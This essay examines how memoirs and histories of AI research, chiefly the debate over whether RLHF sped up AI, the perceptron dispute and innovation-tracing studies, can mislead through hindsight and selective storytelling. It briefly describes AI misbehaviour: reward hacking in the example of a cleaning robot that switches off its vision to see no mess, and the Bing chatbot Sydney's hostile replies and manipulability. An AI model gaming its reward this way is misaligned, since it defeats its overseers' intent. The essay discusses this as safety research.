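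But the larger model in this comparison was ordinary GPT-3, which had not had supervised training (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The smaller model had first learned to copy answers written by hired workers, called labelers, and had then gone through RLHF. Its win therefore shows the combined effect of the two stages, and we can't tell how much was due to RLHF.

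Ouyang and colleagues report a more useful comparison in the same paper, between two models with 175 billion parameters. One had only been trained to copy the labelers' answers, and the other had also gone through RLHF. People preferred the RLHF model's answers to the first model's 73.4% of the time, and to ordinary GPT-3's 85% of the time.

This is decent evidence that RLHF improved the answers, and it counts against Christiano's view that imitation worked nearly as well. But the RLHF model also had more human help, because labelers' example answers covered about 13,000 prompts and RLHF added rankings of answers to 33,000. Without RLHF, OpenAI might have put the extra effort into more and better examples. We also can't work out from a preference of 73.4% how many people would have used the weaker chatbot. It might have seemed nearly as impressive to someone who had never talked to a language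 model.

Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, raised a different problem. The model had trained on the labelers' judgements, so it had probably learned to please them in particular. Ngo wrote in a footnote that this didn't change his point much. When a reader asked why not, he conceded that it could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

He may have conceded too much. Ouyang and colleagues had also hired a separate group of labelers who produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. In another test, reward models predicted the preferences of labelers outside their training data 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers in it. So the model had learned more than the tastes of a few individuals. It could still have learned to please hired labelers in general, who may not want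 the same things as users. The new group came from the same suppliers as the old one, and the researchers called their test with this group preliminary.

Anyone can check all of this in the paper without relying on Christiano's or Ngo's memory. Christiano co-wrote the paper, so it is odd that his post didn't discuss these results. The post's main text didn't mention ChatGPT either. Ngo takes the omissions as a reason to trust Christiano's reasoning less, which seems fair, but we can't infer from them how much RLHF mattered.

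Both critics also cite Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in early 2023, which soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka took it as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but said he was relying on guesses by the blogger Gwern about how Microsoft had trained it. Three years later, Ngo stated the absence of RLHF as fact in his post. One commenter had replied to Habryka that Microsoft seemed to have done the supervised training badly. Gwern pointed out that Sydney could search the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it. Even if Gwern guessed right, Sydney's failures don't show how good a well-made chatbot without RLHF could have been.

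### Histories that nobody observed

Some of Christiano's defence is even harder to test. He argued that holding back RLHF would have created an "overhang", in which people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Ngo replied that such arguments are unfalsifiable in practice, because one can always imagine an alternative that turned out worse.

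A commenter thought Ngo had misread the argument. In the commenter's version, nobody denies that faster progress now brings dangerous AI sooner, but proponents hope that less computing power will be available when it arrives. Systems would then improve more slowly at the most dangerous stage, giving researchers more time to study them. This argument is coherent and might be right, but testing it directly would require comparing our history with one in which the race started later.

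Ngo wants readers to treat appeals to hard-to-evaluate alternatives as rationalisation unless the author has already shown a lot of integrity. The rule is understandable, but it would also apply to his own claim that the launch of ChatGPT was one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, which compares what happened with a world in which OpenAI didn't launch it.

Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, asked Ngo for a more careful account of what safety research had achieved. Ngo replied that this would require comparisons he didn't think anyone could make reliably. Marks thought most of Christiano's arguments looked solid in retrospect, though he has an obvious stake in the answer. He also observed that retrospectives are biased towards action, because the effects of doing something are easier to see than the effects of not doing it.

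A memoirist may also think mostly about alternatives in which they themselves acted differently. *Finding fault*, a study of how people assign responsibility within teams, suggests that team members might give such alternatives too much weight when judging their colleagues. This is only a conjecture, since the study's participants were outside observers.

### The critic as a witness

Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he is also writing about his own past. Many of his claims begin with "I remember" or "my understanding is", and he admits that he doesn't remember well how the ChatGPT team justified the launch on safety grounds.

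He is unusually willing to make himself look bad. He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. When he reread an old post about the safety community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. The forum's record confirms the vote, but he reconstructed the reason years later.

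People rarely invent embarrassing facts about themselves, so these admissions are fairly credible. They can still benefit the person making them, because confessing to a fault makes it easier to accuse others of it. One commenter suggested that Ngo's contrarian views had brought him a good deal of status and that he too might be following incentives. Ngo accepts that readers should be more sceptical of him because he recommends sacrifices while enjoying money and prestige that he owes partly to OpenAI.

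Ngo also retracted his post's claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data and computing power. One commenter had pointed to evidence that OpenAI kept the paper back for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo said he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as team leader and senior author. An earlier passage in the post still counts the paper's release against Amodei's judgement.

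Ngo deserves credit for correcting this in public. The mistake is still worrying, because a reader who knew he had worked at OpenAI could easily have taken the claim for inside knowledge, when anyone could have made the same inference from the list of authors.

Other participants can sometimes confirm an insider's memory. Like Ngo, a commenter who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI remembered people defending WebGPT as a way to make models more honest. He also remembered telling them at the time that this was a bad argument. His comment gives some support to Ngo's account, though he had just read it and might have remembered less otherwise. His memory of having been right deserves more caution, because people misremember their own predictions.

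Christiano and Ngo both show the habit that Gilbert and Mulkay described. Christiano writes that the safety community takes weak arguments too seriously and that his critics mostly don't engage with the details. Ngo attributes much of Christiano's position to the pressures of working at OpenAI. To his credit, Ngo explains his own past views the same way, but he presents his current ones as the result of clearer thinking. Either man could be right about the other's motives and wrong about RLHF.

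### What outsiders get wrong

Historians should not ignore insiders. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes that the aggressive scaling favoured by Amodei, Irving and Christiano set off a destabilising race. He was referring to GPT-2, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling it up.

The denial is convenient for Christiano, now that many people in AI safety regret the race. But it is specific, and several former colleagues could contradict it if it were false. It also reached the public through Ngo, who was criticising Christiano and had little reason to protect him. It is probably true, though an email from the time would be much better evidence.

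An outsider could easily get this wrong. Christiano worked at OpenAI, wanted to use RLHF on language models, and counts early language-model training among the ways he sped up AI, but that doesn't mean he wanted a bigger GPT-2. A historian who knows only which people worked together will tend to assume that they agreed.

Insiders can also explain why documents from the time are misleading. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who joined in 2018, wrote in a comment on *What just happened?* that the company guided researchers away from discussing existential risk in public. If someone asked, they were to call such worries alarmism inspired by science fiction and steer the conversation towards benefits such as better health care. She said it took months of internal pressure to relax this guidance. A historian who relied on DeepMind's public statements from those years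 would underestimate how worried some of its researchers were. She also said that her training and caution still kept her from saying much more about the company's distrust of other labs.

### When the author's word is enough

It makes sense to believe researchers about what they did and which options they considered unless there is a reason not to, especially if colleagues could object or the claim doesn't make them look good. In the comments on his post, Christiano said he had expected methods that go beyond RLHF, such as debate, to start working on much smaller models, and had been wrong by a factor of about 100. He found the most compelling argument against his work to be that he could have waited for other people to develop RLHF. This is easy to believe because it weakens his case. It also makes his retrospective look less defensive than Ngo suggests.

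Claims about what someone used to believe need a dated record. Habryka recalled Christiano saying years earlier that RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, but admitted that he might be misremembering. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF sooner or later. Both could be right, since Christiano could have expected this without expecting RLHF to have such a large commercial effect. Some of their earlier discussions were online, so they could have checked them.

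Even records from the time need careful reading. A commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky, a frequent critic of OpenAI's approach, had liked the RLHF paper when it came out. Ngo called this surprising and said it might move him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time. Another commenter then found that Yudkowsky had been praising a later paper on summarisation, mainly because the researchers had realised that their method would break down if pushed too far, and had measured when it did.

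An insider's claim about someone else's motives is weak evidence unless the insider can say what they saw or heard. Ngo's mistake about Amodei shows how easily people can mistake an inference for a memory.

Authors' own accounts are weakest as evidence of how much their work changed the world. Christiano would probably have written that RLHF did little harm whether or not it was true, and Ngo's criticism of the whole field depends partly on RLHF having done a lot of harm. A controlled comparison like OpenAI's can show how much a method improved a model's answers. To work out how many weeks the method sped up progress, a historian also has to estimate how many people would have used a worse chatbot, how much investors would have spent, and how soon another lab would have caught up. Memoirists should at least give a range for each of these, so that readers can see which guess the conclusion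 depends on.

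## Coherence imposed after the fact

Even if everyone who worked on RLHF remembered the work perfectly and described it honestly, a historian could still turn their accounts into a misleading story by leaving out the points where the research could have gone another way.

Suppose a project involved six decisions, each with three reasonable options. A history that reports only the chosen options reads like a six-step path to the result. It leaves out the twelve rejected options and 728 of the 3⁶ = 729 possible routes. Many of those routes might have led to the same result, but a reader who sees only the six chosen steps can't tell whether they would have.

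Imposed coherence is the error of retelling an uncertain, branching search as a straight path to its result. It can distort the history of even a single project, without any selection of successful projects over failed ones. It probably also worsens hindsight bias, because a result at the end of a straight path looks easy to foresee.

### Whig history

Historians have long called a version of this fault "Whig history". Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, criticised historians who sided with Protestants and with the Whigs, the English party that took credit for limiting the power of kings. These historians tended "to praise revolutions provided they have been successful" and to tell a story that ratified the present.

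A historian who praises only successful revolutions will make revolution look like a good idea, which misleads anyone who wants advice from history. Butterfield thought all history was liable to such fallacies unless it was detailed historical research. If he was right, short general histories are most at risk, and most accounts of AI safety are short.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argues that science textbooks have a similar effect. One of his examples is Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist whom textbooks credit with defining a chemical element. Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional definition that goes back at least to Aristotle, and he gave it only to argue that elements don't exist. Kuhn considered this mistake trivial in itself, but he worried that many such mistakes together give the impression that scientists invented or discovered the contents of modern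 textbooks one piece at a time.

Kuhn also thought that scientists write the history of their own research backwards. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes him on this and documents a case from AI.

### The official history of the perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, at Cornell in the late 1950s. The first large machine had 400 inputs arranged as a retina, 512 intermediate units and 8 outputs. It learned to classify simple images by adjusting the strength of the connections in its final layer. The perceptron's main rival was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

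In the usual story, Rosenblatt made extravagant claims for his machine. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two supporters of symbolic AI at MIT, then proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that such networks had severe limits, and researchers sensibly gave up on them until the 1980s. Triple Ampersand (2020) describes an even simpler version, in which the book led to a decade and a half without any AI research. Symbolic AI actually dominated the field in those years, and companies were selling it by the early 1980s.

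Olazaran found a messier history in papers from the time and in interviews with the researchers. Rosenblatt himself had described the perceptron's limits in a 1962 book that listed fifteen open problems. One was how to train the earlier layers of a network efficiently. Another was how to separate a figure from its background, which he counted among the "most baffling impediments" to progress. Minsky and Papert later used a version of this problem, deciding whether a figure is all in one piece, as one of their main examples.

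A single trainable layer can't compute some simple functions. Suppose an output should switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The inputs add w₁ and w₂ to a total, and the output switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t. The output must stay off when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least as large as t, so the output wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

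An extra unit in the middle solves the problem. It responds only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the total. With w₁ and w₂ set to 1 and t set to 0.5, the total is 1 for either input alone and 0 for both, as required. Researchers knew by the early 1960s that extra layers could help, but they didn't have a good general method for training them.

Minsky and Papert's proofs were about networks with a single trainable layer. The claim that did most to discredit neural networks as a whole was that extending them to more layers would be sterile. Minsky and Papert offered this without proof, as an "intuitive judgement", and described settling the question as an important research problem.

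Even the proofs in *Perceptrons* could be interpreted in different ways. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people also struggle to see whether a complicated figure is in one piece. The book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Block thought the same weakness was excusable in a machine meant to imitate human perception.

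The dates don't fit the usual story very well either. Two of the three main American groups had left the field before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to signal processing for things like antennas and telephone systems. The group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding for neural networks in 1966 and started building a robot that used symbolic methods. But Minsky had been making his case since around 1960, so his arguments could have had an effect long before 1969.

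Rosenblatt continued his work until his death in 1971 but couldn't get money for a large machine. Military funders had started to ask for more practical results in the mid-1960s. Competition for money was also one reason Minsky and Papert attacked perceptrons, as they thought work on neural networks was wasting funds and effort.

Later researchers used the absence of neural network research as evidence against neural networks. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, wrote that the lack of specific competing hypotheses about how intelligence works was part of the case for their approach. This argument shows survivorship bias, because a rival approach that has lost its funding and most of its researchers will produce fewer hypotheses whether or not it was right.

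The story changed again when neural networks came back. In 1981 Minsky told a journalist that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book had "put a stop to those". By 1988 Papert was pointing out that more than half of the book reported findings in favour of perceptrons, and that AI researchers had appropriated it as proof that neural networks were bad. Both statements may be true, but each suited the standing of neural networks at the time. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert also complained that the standard history cast him in a "romantic story" in which two daughter sciences of cybernetics were the fairytale sisters.

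In a 1996 article, Olazaran argued that the official version of the dispute was a product of the rise of symbolic AI and helped to legitimise it. He goes too far in his thesis when he says that technical superiority can't explain why one side won, on the grounds that the dispute itself determines what counts as superior. Nobody in 1969 had a good way to train networks with several layers, which would have held the field back even with generous funding.

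His interviews also took place around 1989, when neural networks were popular again. Widrow told him he had always thought the book was beside the point, which was easier to say in 1989 than in 1970. Rosenblatt's list of problems is better evidence because he published it before anyone knew how the dispute would end.

### Tracing successes backwards

The perceptron's official history developed without anyone planning it. In the 1960s, two US government agencies funded deliberate attempts to trace successful technologies back to the research behind them, and got almost opposite results.

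The Defense Department's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapons systems, including missiles, radar and a torpedo, each an upgrade of an earlier system. Teams of scientists and engineers listed the advances that were new in each upgrade and traced them back to "events", in which somebody had a novel idea and applied it. The work took about 40 person-years. Sherwin and colleagues reported that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events, while only 0.3% came from undirected science.

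The National Science Foundation, which exists largely to fund basic research, then commissioned TRACES, a study of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic materials for computer memory, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. About 70% of the events it found were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge without special regard for any application.

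| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 upgraded weapons systems | 5 new civilian innovations |
| How far back | About 20 years | As far as the 1850s |
| Share of events from undirected or non-mission research | 0.3% | About 70% |

The time limit is the most obvious difference, and the published figures allow a rough check of its effect. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented events (those aimed at a specific application).

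If 70 of 100 events were non-mission, a 20-year limit would remove 49 of those and leave 21. It would leave about 19 of the other 30 events if they were all mission-oriented, and at most 30 if they were all late development work. The choice of date alone would therefore lower the non-mission share from 70% to between 41% and 53%, a large drop that still leaves it far above 0.3%.

Much of the rest probably comes from what the two studies counted. Hindsight looked only at what was new in an upgrade, so it ignored science the earlier system had already used. Its definition of an event also required an engineering application, which could exclude a discovery that later engineers merely relied on. TRACES left each team to classify its own events without such detailed rules. The same work, such as developing a new material, could count as technology in Hindsight and as non-mission research in TRACES.

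Both studies reported their results as shares of events, which gave every event equal weight. The invention of the transistor, one of the few events that Hindsight attributed to basic science, counted no more than any other, though it made modern computers possible and so changed what weapons could do.

The sponsors could also influence the findings without being dishonest. Each agency studied the kind of technology it cared about, over a period that suited its own work. The wording was negotiable too. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* that an early version of the Hindsight report had called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small". After federal science agencies expressed concern, the final version said that recent research had contributed most when it was "oriented".

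Sherwin and colleagues didn't dispute the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought it reached engineers mainly as established theory, through handbooks, textbooks and university courses. This would explain why tracing tends to miss it. An engineer who uses something from an undergraduate course is unlikely to remember it as an event, and the textbook may be wrong about who discovered it.

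A 1974 review of research on innovation, also in *Science*, identified a problem that affects both kinds of tracing. Nearly all of its sources were retrospective, so they probably made innovation look much more rational and orderly than it was. According to the review, first-hand accounts partly made up for this. Memoirs have this advantage, whatever their other faults, because someone who was there is more likely to remember the confusion.

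### The ancestors of RLHF

The starting date of a history of RLHF also affects what kind of people seem to have invented it. A history that starts in 2017 is mostly about researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom were worried about advanced AI. One that starts ten years earlier includes people with quite different aims.

In 2008 Brad Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced a system called TAMER. A person watched a program play a game such as Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the moves with the highest predicted approval. One purpose was to let people teach a machine without programming it. TAMER already used a learned model of human judgement, one of RLHF's central ideas.

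From about 2011, researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning had people compare two behaviours instead of scoring one. Riad Akrour and colleagues in France, for example, developed software that showed a person new behaviours, asked which was better and used the answer to improve. Comparisons are useful because people often struggle to score behaviours consistently.

The 2017 paper turned comparisons into rewards with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards that the model predicts for two clips, then

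P(person prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

When the two clips have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is 50%. If clip A's reward is one point higher, the chance rises to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. Chess ratings use much the same idea, with players in place of clips.

Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged this earlier work in 2017. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's, and they described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. The earlier experiments had mostly used small problems or hand-chosen features. The new system could learn Atari games directly from the images on the screen, which was a real advance in the scale and practicality of an idea that others had already tested.

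Histories that begin in 2017 omit the earlier work that the paper acknowledged. The omission matters for the claim that concern about safety explains RLHF. Like the translation researchers, Knox, Stone and Akrour seem to have had other aims, in their case making machines easier to teach. Concern about catastrophic AI evidently wasn't necessary for the basic ideas, but it could still explain why a few people kept working on them and then applied them to language models.

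Going further back won't settle the matter, because there is always earlier work to find. A historian who starts with Bradley and Terry could present RLHF as a triumph of 1950s statistics. The best protection is to choose the starting date for a stated reason before looking at who was working then, and to check whether the conclusion holds for a different date. The conclusion that safety researchers made RLHF practical holds up quite well with an earlier start, but the conclusion that they invented learning from human feedback doesn't.

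### What researchers planned in 2018

A history can also be wrong about what researchers were working toward. In 2018, alignment researchers published three plans for scalable oversight, all of which went beyond RLHF.

*AI Safety via Debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, came out in May. The researchers tested debate with a judge that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. On its own, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two AI debaters argued for different answers by choosing which pixels to reveal, it was right 88.9% of the time. The judge was a small neural network, so the result didn't show how well people would judge debates.

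In October, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei described iterated amplification and tried it on simple algorithmic problems, again without human judges. In November, Jan Leike and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling. They planned to train agents with what is now called RLHF, use those agents to help people evaluate harder tasks, train further agents on those evaluations, and repeat.

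In 2018, RLHF was the first step, and the goal was methods for harder tasks. None of the three papers was a plan for a commercial chatbot.

Later accounts tend to change the order of events. Introductions to alignment often explain RLHF first, then its weaknesses, and then scalable oversight as the response. This is a sensible way to teach the subject, but a reader could easily mistake it for the history. "AI Safety via Debate" came out more than four years before ChatGPT and responded to a limit of human judgement that was visible before anyone had built a successful product with RLHF. A history of commercial AI can make the opposite mistake and treat debate and amplification as early attempts at something that RLHF eventually achieved. RLHF didn't achieve it, because it still depends on people being able to judge the outputs.

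The 2018 papers also help to check Christiano's memory of seeing RLHF as groundwork for methods such as amplification. He co-wrote two of the three plans, and both are consistent with his account, so he didn't invent the motive after ChatGPT became controversial. The papers can't show whether RLHF was good groundwork or settle the argument about how much it sped up AI.

According to Ngo, these researchers then put their engineering effort into RLHF. This is compatible with the plans, because people often get stuck on the first step of a plan or find it more useful than they expected. The researchers may have changed their minds about the goal, kept it and run out of time, or gradually stopped thinking about it. A history that runs straight from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT leaves out the question of which happened, and a historian would need records from 2019 to 2021 to answer it.

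### In defence of knowing the ending

Historians can't include everything, and their knowledge of the present often gives them a good reason to choose one thing over another. In his 1979 article *In Defense of Presentism*, the philosopher David Hull argued that historians need present knowledge to make sense of old evidence and to explain the past to present-day readers. A history of machine learning in 2017 that gave every conference paper equal space would avoid hindsight bias, but it would be too long for almost anyone to finish.

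Critics of tidy histories also choose what to include. Olazaran admits that he had to simplify, and he concentrated on one style of training and a few kinds of network, including those behind the revival of the 1980s. Someone writing in 1975, before that revival, might have chosen differently.

Even Butterfield didn't always follow the advice people take from him. Jardine (2003), in *Whigs and Stories*, notes that by 1949 Butterfield was praising the Scientific Revolution as outshining what had come before. The historian Jack Haughton argues that *The Whig Interpretation of History* itself defends the idea that progress comes from the interaction of opposing parties. If so, the book was criticizing historians who give one party the credit. The perceptron dispute fits this view fairly well. Minsky and Papert identified real limits, Rosenblatt's side kept an important idea alive, and the networks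 of the 1980s needed both that idea and a way to overcome the limits.

The philosopher Hasok Chang distinguishes judging the past by present knowledge from siding with whoever won at the time. His example is the eighteenth-century dispute over phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning materials released. Antoine Lavoisier won with a theory based on oxygen, but he also wrongly believed that all acids contain oxygen and that heat is a substance. Kuhn notes that the phlogiston theory had explained why metals are so alike, while Lavoisier's theory discouraged chemists from asking. A historian who judged the dispute by modern chemistry would give the defenders of phlogiston some credit.

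Later research can also correct a history of RLHF. In 2023, researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It matched or beat the usual method on several tasks, which suggests that the comparisons mattered more than some of the other parts of RLHF. Without this result, a historian who knew only that RLHF had succeeded might have credited every part of it.

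But present knowledge can also produce a new official story. Rosenblatt acknowledged that he didn't know how to train the kind of networks that eventually succeeded. Now that neural networks dominate AI, though, it is tempting to retell the perceptron dispute with him as a prophet and Minsky as the villain.

### Would people at the time have recognised the story?

One practical test of a history is whether an informed person at the time would have recognised each of its statements about what people were trying to do, what options they had or why they chose one. The evidence should come from records from that period.

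| Statement | Would people have recognised it at the time? |
|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that networks with several trainable layers were a dead end. | No. They called this an intuitive judgement. |
| The 2017 paper scaled up earlier work on learning from preferences. | Yes. Its authors described it that way. |
| The authors of the 2017 paper set out to build a better chatbot. | No. Their experiments used games and simulated robots. |
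| In 2018, RLHF was a first step towards supervising more capable systems. | Yes, at least among the people who wrote the plans. |
| Researchers first proposed debate after RLHF chatbots had shown their faults. | No. The proposal came first. |

The test doesn't apply to consequences. As the philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out, nobody in 1618 could have said that the Thirty Years' War had begun, but it had. It is also true that the 2017 paper led to a standard method for training chatbots. The mistake is to treat that consequence as the authors' aim, or to assume that their choices were good because they led to it.

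A statement that fails the test for lack of documents may still be true, because people don't write down all their reasons and some organisations, such as MIRI, kept most of their research private. The historian can report such a statement as a participant's memory. A statement that the documents contradict, such as the first one in the table, is much less credible.

Contemporary documents also differ from one another, often because their authors wanted different things from their readers. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron's successors to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. The Navy was paying for the project and had announced it at a press event, where Rosenblatt gave a demonstration. Four years later he published his fifteen unsolved problems in a book for other researchers. A historian who had only the newspaper would find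 the official story of extravagant claims convincing, but the book gives little sign of where that story came from.

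## Whether forgotten work had the same traits

Even an accurate history of RLHF would cover only one success. Finding out whether RLHF's traits mattered requires looking for the same traits in work that failed. Around 1970, researchers at the University of Sussex did this for industrial innovations, after finding almost no studies of failures in the literature. They found what Freeman (1971), in *Diffusion of Technical Innovation*, called a "strong mythologising process" in biographies of inventors and case studies of successful innovations.

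### Successes and failures in pairs

The Sussex study, Project SAPPHO, compared pairs of innovations. Both innovators in a pair had used similar technology to enter the same market, but one had succeeded and the other had failed, usually judged by market share. The researchers identified about 50 pairs in two industries, chemicals and scientific instruments, and finished studying 29. They typically held three to six interviews about each innovation, some of them with customers and other outsiders, and tried to collect 201 measures for each pair.

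Only a few of the 201 measures separated the successes from the failures. Freeman lists five consistent differences. The successful innovators:

- understood users' needs much better
- paid much more attention to marketing
- did their development work more efficiently, though not necessarily faster
- made better use of outside technology and scientific advice
- put more senior people with greater authority in charge.

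Firm size, the size of the research department, growth rate, formal management techniques, publication policy and incentives had no apparent relation to success. Almost all the innovators, successful or not, ran into bugs, and almost all organised their research, formed project teams, took out patents and tried to make forecasts. A historian who had studied only the successes could have recommended any of these practices.

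Even if none of the 201 measures had mattered, about 10 would have separated the two groups by chance at the usual 5% significance level (201 × 0.05). Many of the measures also overlap, so a chance result on one question about marketing would tend to come with chance results on others, and together they could look like a consistent theme.

The study could also have missed traits that mattered. In a simple test on 29 pairs, a trait passes only if the successful side has more of it in at least 21. A trait that favoured the successful side in 65% of all such pairs would pass only about a quarter of the time. So SAPPHO is decent evidence that publication policy made no large difference, but it can't rule out a modest one.

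Radosevic and Yoruk (2012), in *SAPPHO Revisited*, report that 122 of the measures were statistically significant, which would be 61% of them, far more than "a few". Freeman's report is probably more reliable because it came from the project itself. The 122 may have been the measures that the team kept for further analysis.

Radosevic and Yoruk's own study is more helpful. They compared 45 pairs of software and machine tool innovations from firms in Central and Eastern Europe and found, as SAPPHO had, that the more successful innovators understood users and markets better. If this had been one of SAPPHO's chance results, it probably wouldn't have turned up again forty years later in different industries.

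Hindsight bias could explain why SAPPHO found that successful innovators understood their users better. The people interviewed knew how their products had done, and a manager whose product flopped may conclude that the firm misunderstood its customers. The interviewers checked these accounts with outsiders, but the outsiders knew the result too. Success in market share is also close to a measure of how well a firm satisfied its users. The finding that successful innovators usually spent more money and used larger teams, even when the firm was smaller, is harder to attribute to memory. But firms may spend more on products that already look promising.

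SAPPHO's main finding does fit RLHF. AI companies had language models that were hard to direct, and RLHF made them easier to use. This could explain why companies adopted it, but a method can meet a company's needs without making anyone safer.

### Persistence when a field changes

Histories of research often credit people who stuck with an unpopular idea. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied persistence among 5,359 machine-learning researchers who published at the ICML or NeurIPS conferences between 2003 and 2012. At the end of 2012, a neural network called AlexNet recognised images so well that much of the field turned to deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Bao and colleagues followed the researchers' papers at the two conferences until 2022.

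A researcher's persistence score, from 0 to 100, measured how closely their papers in a given year resembled their earlier ones. Impact was the papers' average citation rank, also from 0 to 100, among papers from the same conference and year. After 2012, researchers who scored 10 points higher on persistence published about 0.28 more papers a year, but their papers ranked about 1.8 points lower. The difference in rank was not clear in the first three years, but it grew over the rest of the decade.

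The data cover people only in the years when they published at these conferences, so survivorship bias is a threat here too. The number of researchers with usable data fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Bao and colleagues put the people who had left back into the analysis under different assumptions:

| Assumption about people who left | Change in citation rank for 10 more points of persistence |
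|---|---|
| Leave them out | −1.8 |
| They kept their earlier level of impact | −1.9 |
| They had no impact at all | +0.5, indistinguishable from zero |
| They ranked at the very bottom of their group | +0.4, indistinguishable from zero |

Bao and colleagues consider the last two assumptions too extreme because the departures show the opposite pattern. The people who left were mostly junior, less productive and less cited, and their earlier persistence didn't clearly affect whether they left. Their old papers were still cited, though less often than those of people who stayed.

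This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on how persistent people were before 2013. The more worrying case is a researcher who switched to deep learning after 2012, did badly and stopped publishing at these conferences. The absence of such people would make switching look better than it was, and the data don't show what they worked on after they left. Bao and colleagues matched 926 persistent researchers with 926 less persistent ones who had similar records before 2013. The persistent ones published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was about one point lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

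The effect on output is well supported and more certain than the effect on impact. Either way, the study provides little evidence that persistence leads to influential work, at least in fast-changing fields.

Whether someone counts as persistent also depends on what they persist with. A researcher who kept working on the same problem but switched to deep learning would count as less persistent in this study. By that measure, the people who took RLHF from Atari games to language models changed direction, although someone writing a memoir might praise them for holding to one idea for years. MIRI's researchers also spent several years on their 2017 programme before its leaders lost hope in it. Someone who wants to credit RLHF's success to persistence would have to define persistence, without looking at the results, in a way that includes the RLHF researchers but excludes MIRI's.

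### Five problems from one paper

Comparing projects is difficult partly because they differ in so many ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) happens to allow a better comparison. It describes five problems, illustrates each with the same imaginary cleaning robot and proposes experiments for all of them. The problems therefore had the same authors, much the same framing and the same publicity.

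The first problem is side effects, as when the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to do its job. In reward hacking, the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess in the office, so it switches off its own vision. Scalable oversight is about training the robot when people can check its work only occasionally. Safe exploration is about keeping it from trying something disastrous while it learns, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is about what happens when the robot learns in an office and then has to work in a factory.

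| Problem | Earlier research in 2016 | Later research | Use by AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Little | Penalties for simple agents, then mostly tests of language-model agents | Written guidance and limits on tools |
| Reward hacking | Little | Active, increasingly on language models | A recognised fault that developers look for in training |
| Scalable oversight | Some | RLHF, debate and iterated amplification | RLHF is standard |
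| Safe exploration | A lot | A large academic literature | Mostly isolated training environments |
| Distributional shift | A lot | A large literature under several names | Tests on unusual inputs |

Side effects had the most surprising fate. Amodei and colleagues suggested subtracting a penalty from the robot's reward for changing its surroundings:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, starting state)

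Here d measures how different the two states are, and λ sets how much the difference matters. If the route through the vase earns 10 points and the route around it earns 9, any penalty above 1 for breaking the vase will make the robot go around. But this robot would also try to stop people from changing anything. A better penalty compares the current state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Even then, "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

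Researchers made progress on avoiding side effects. One group penalised agents for making states unreachable. Breaking a vase, for example, makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. DeepMind's *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewarded agents for remaining able to do other tasks later. A related method treats the stated reward as incomplete. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide to AI accidents, cited that method as proof that practical progress was possible.

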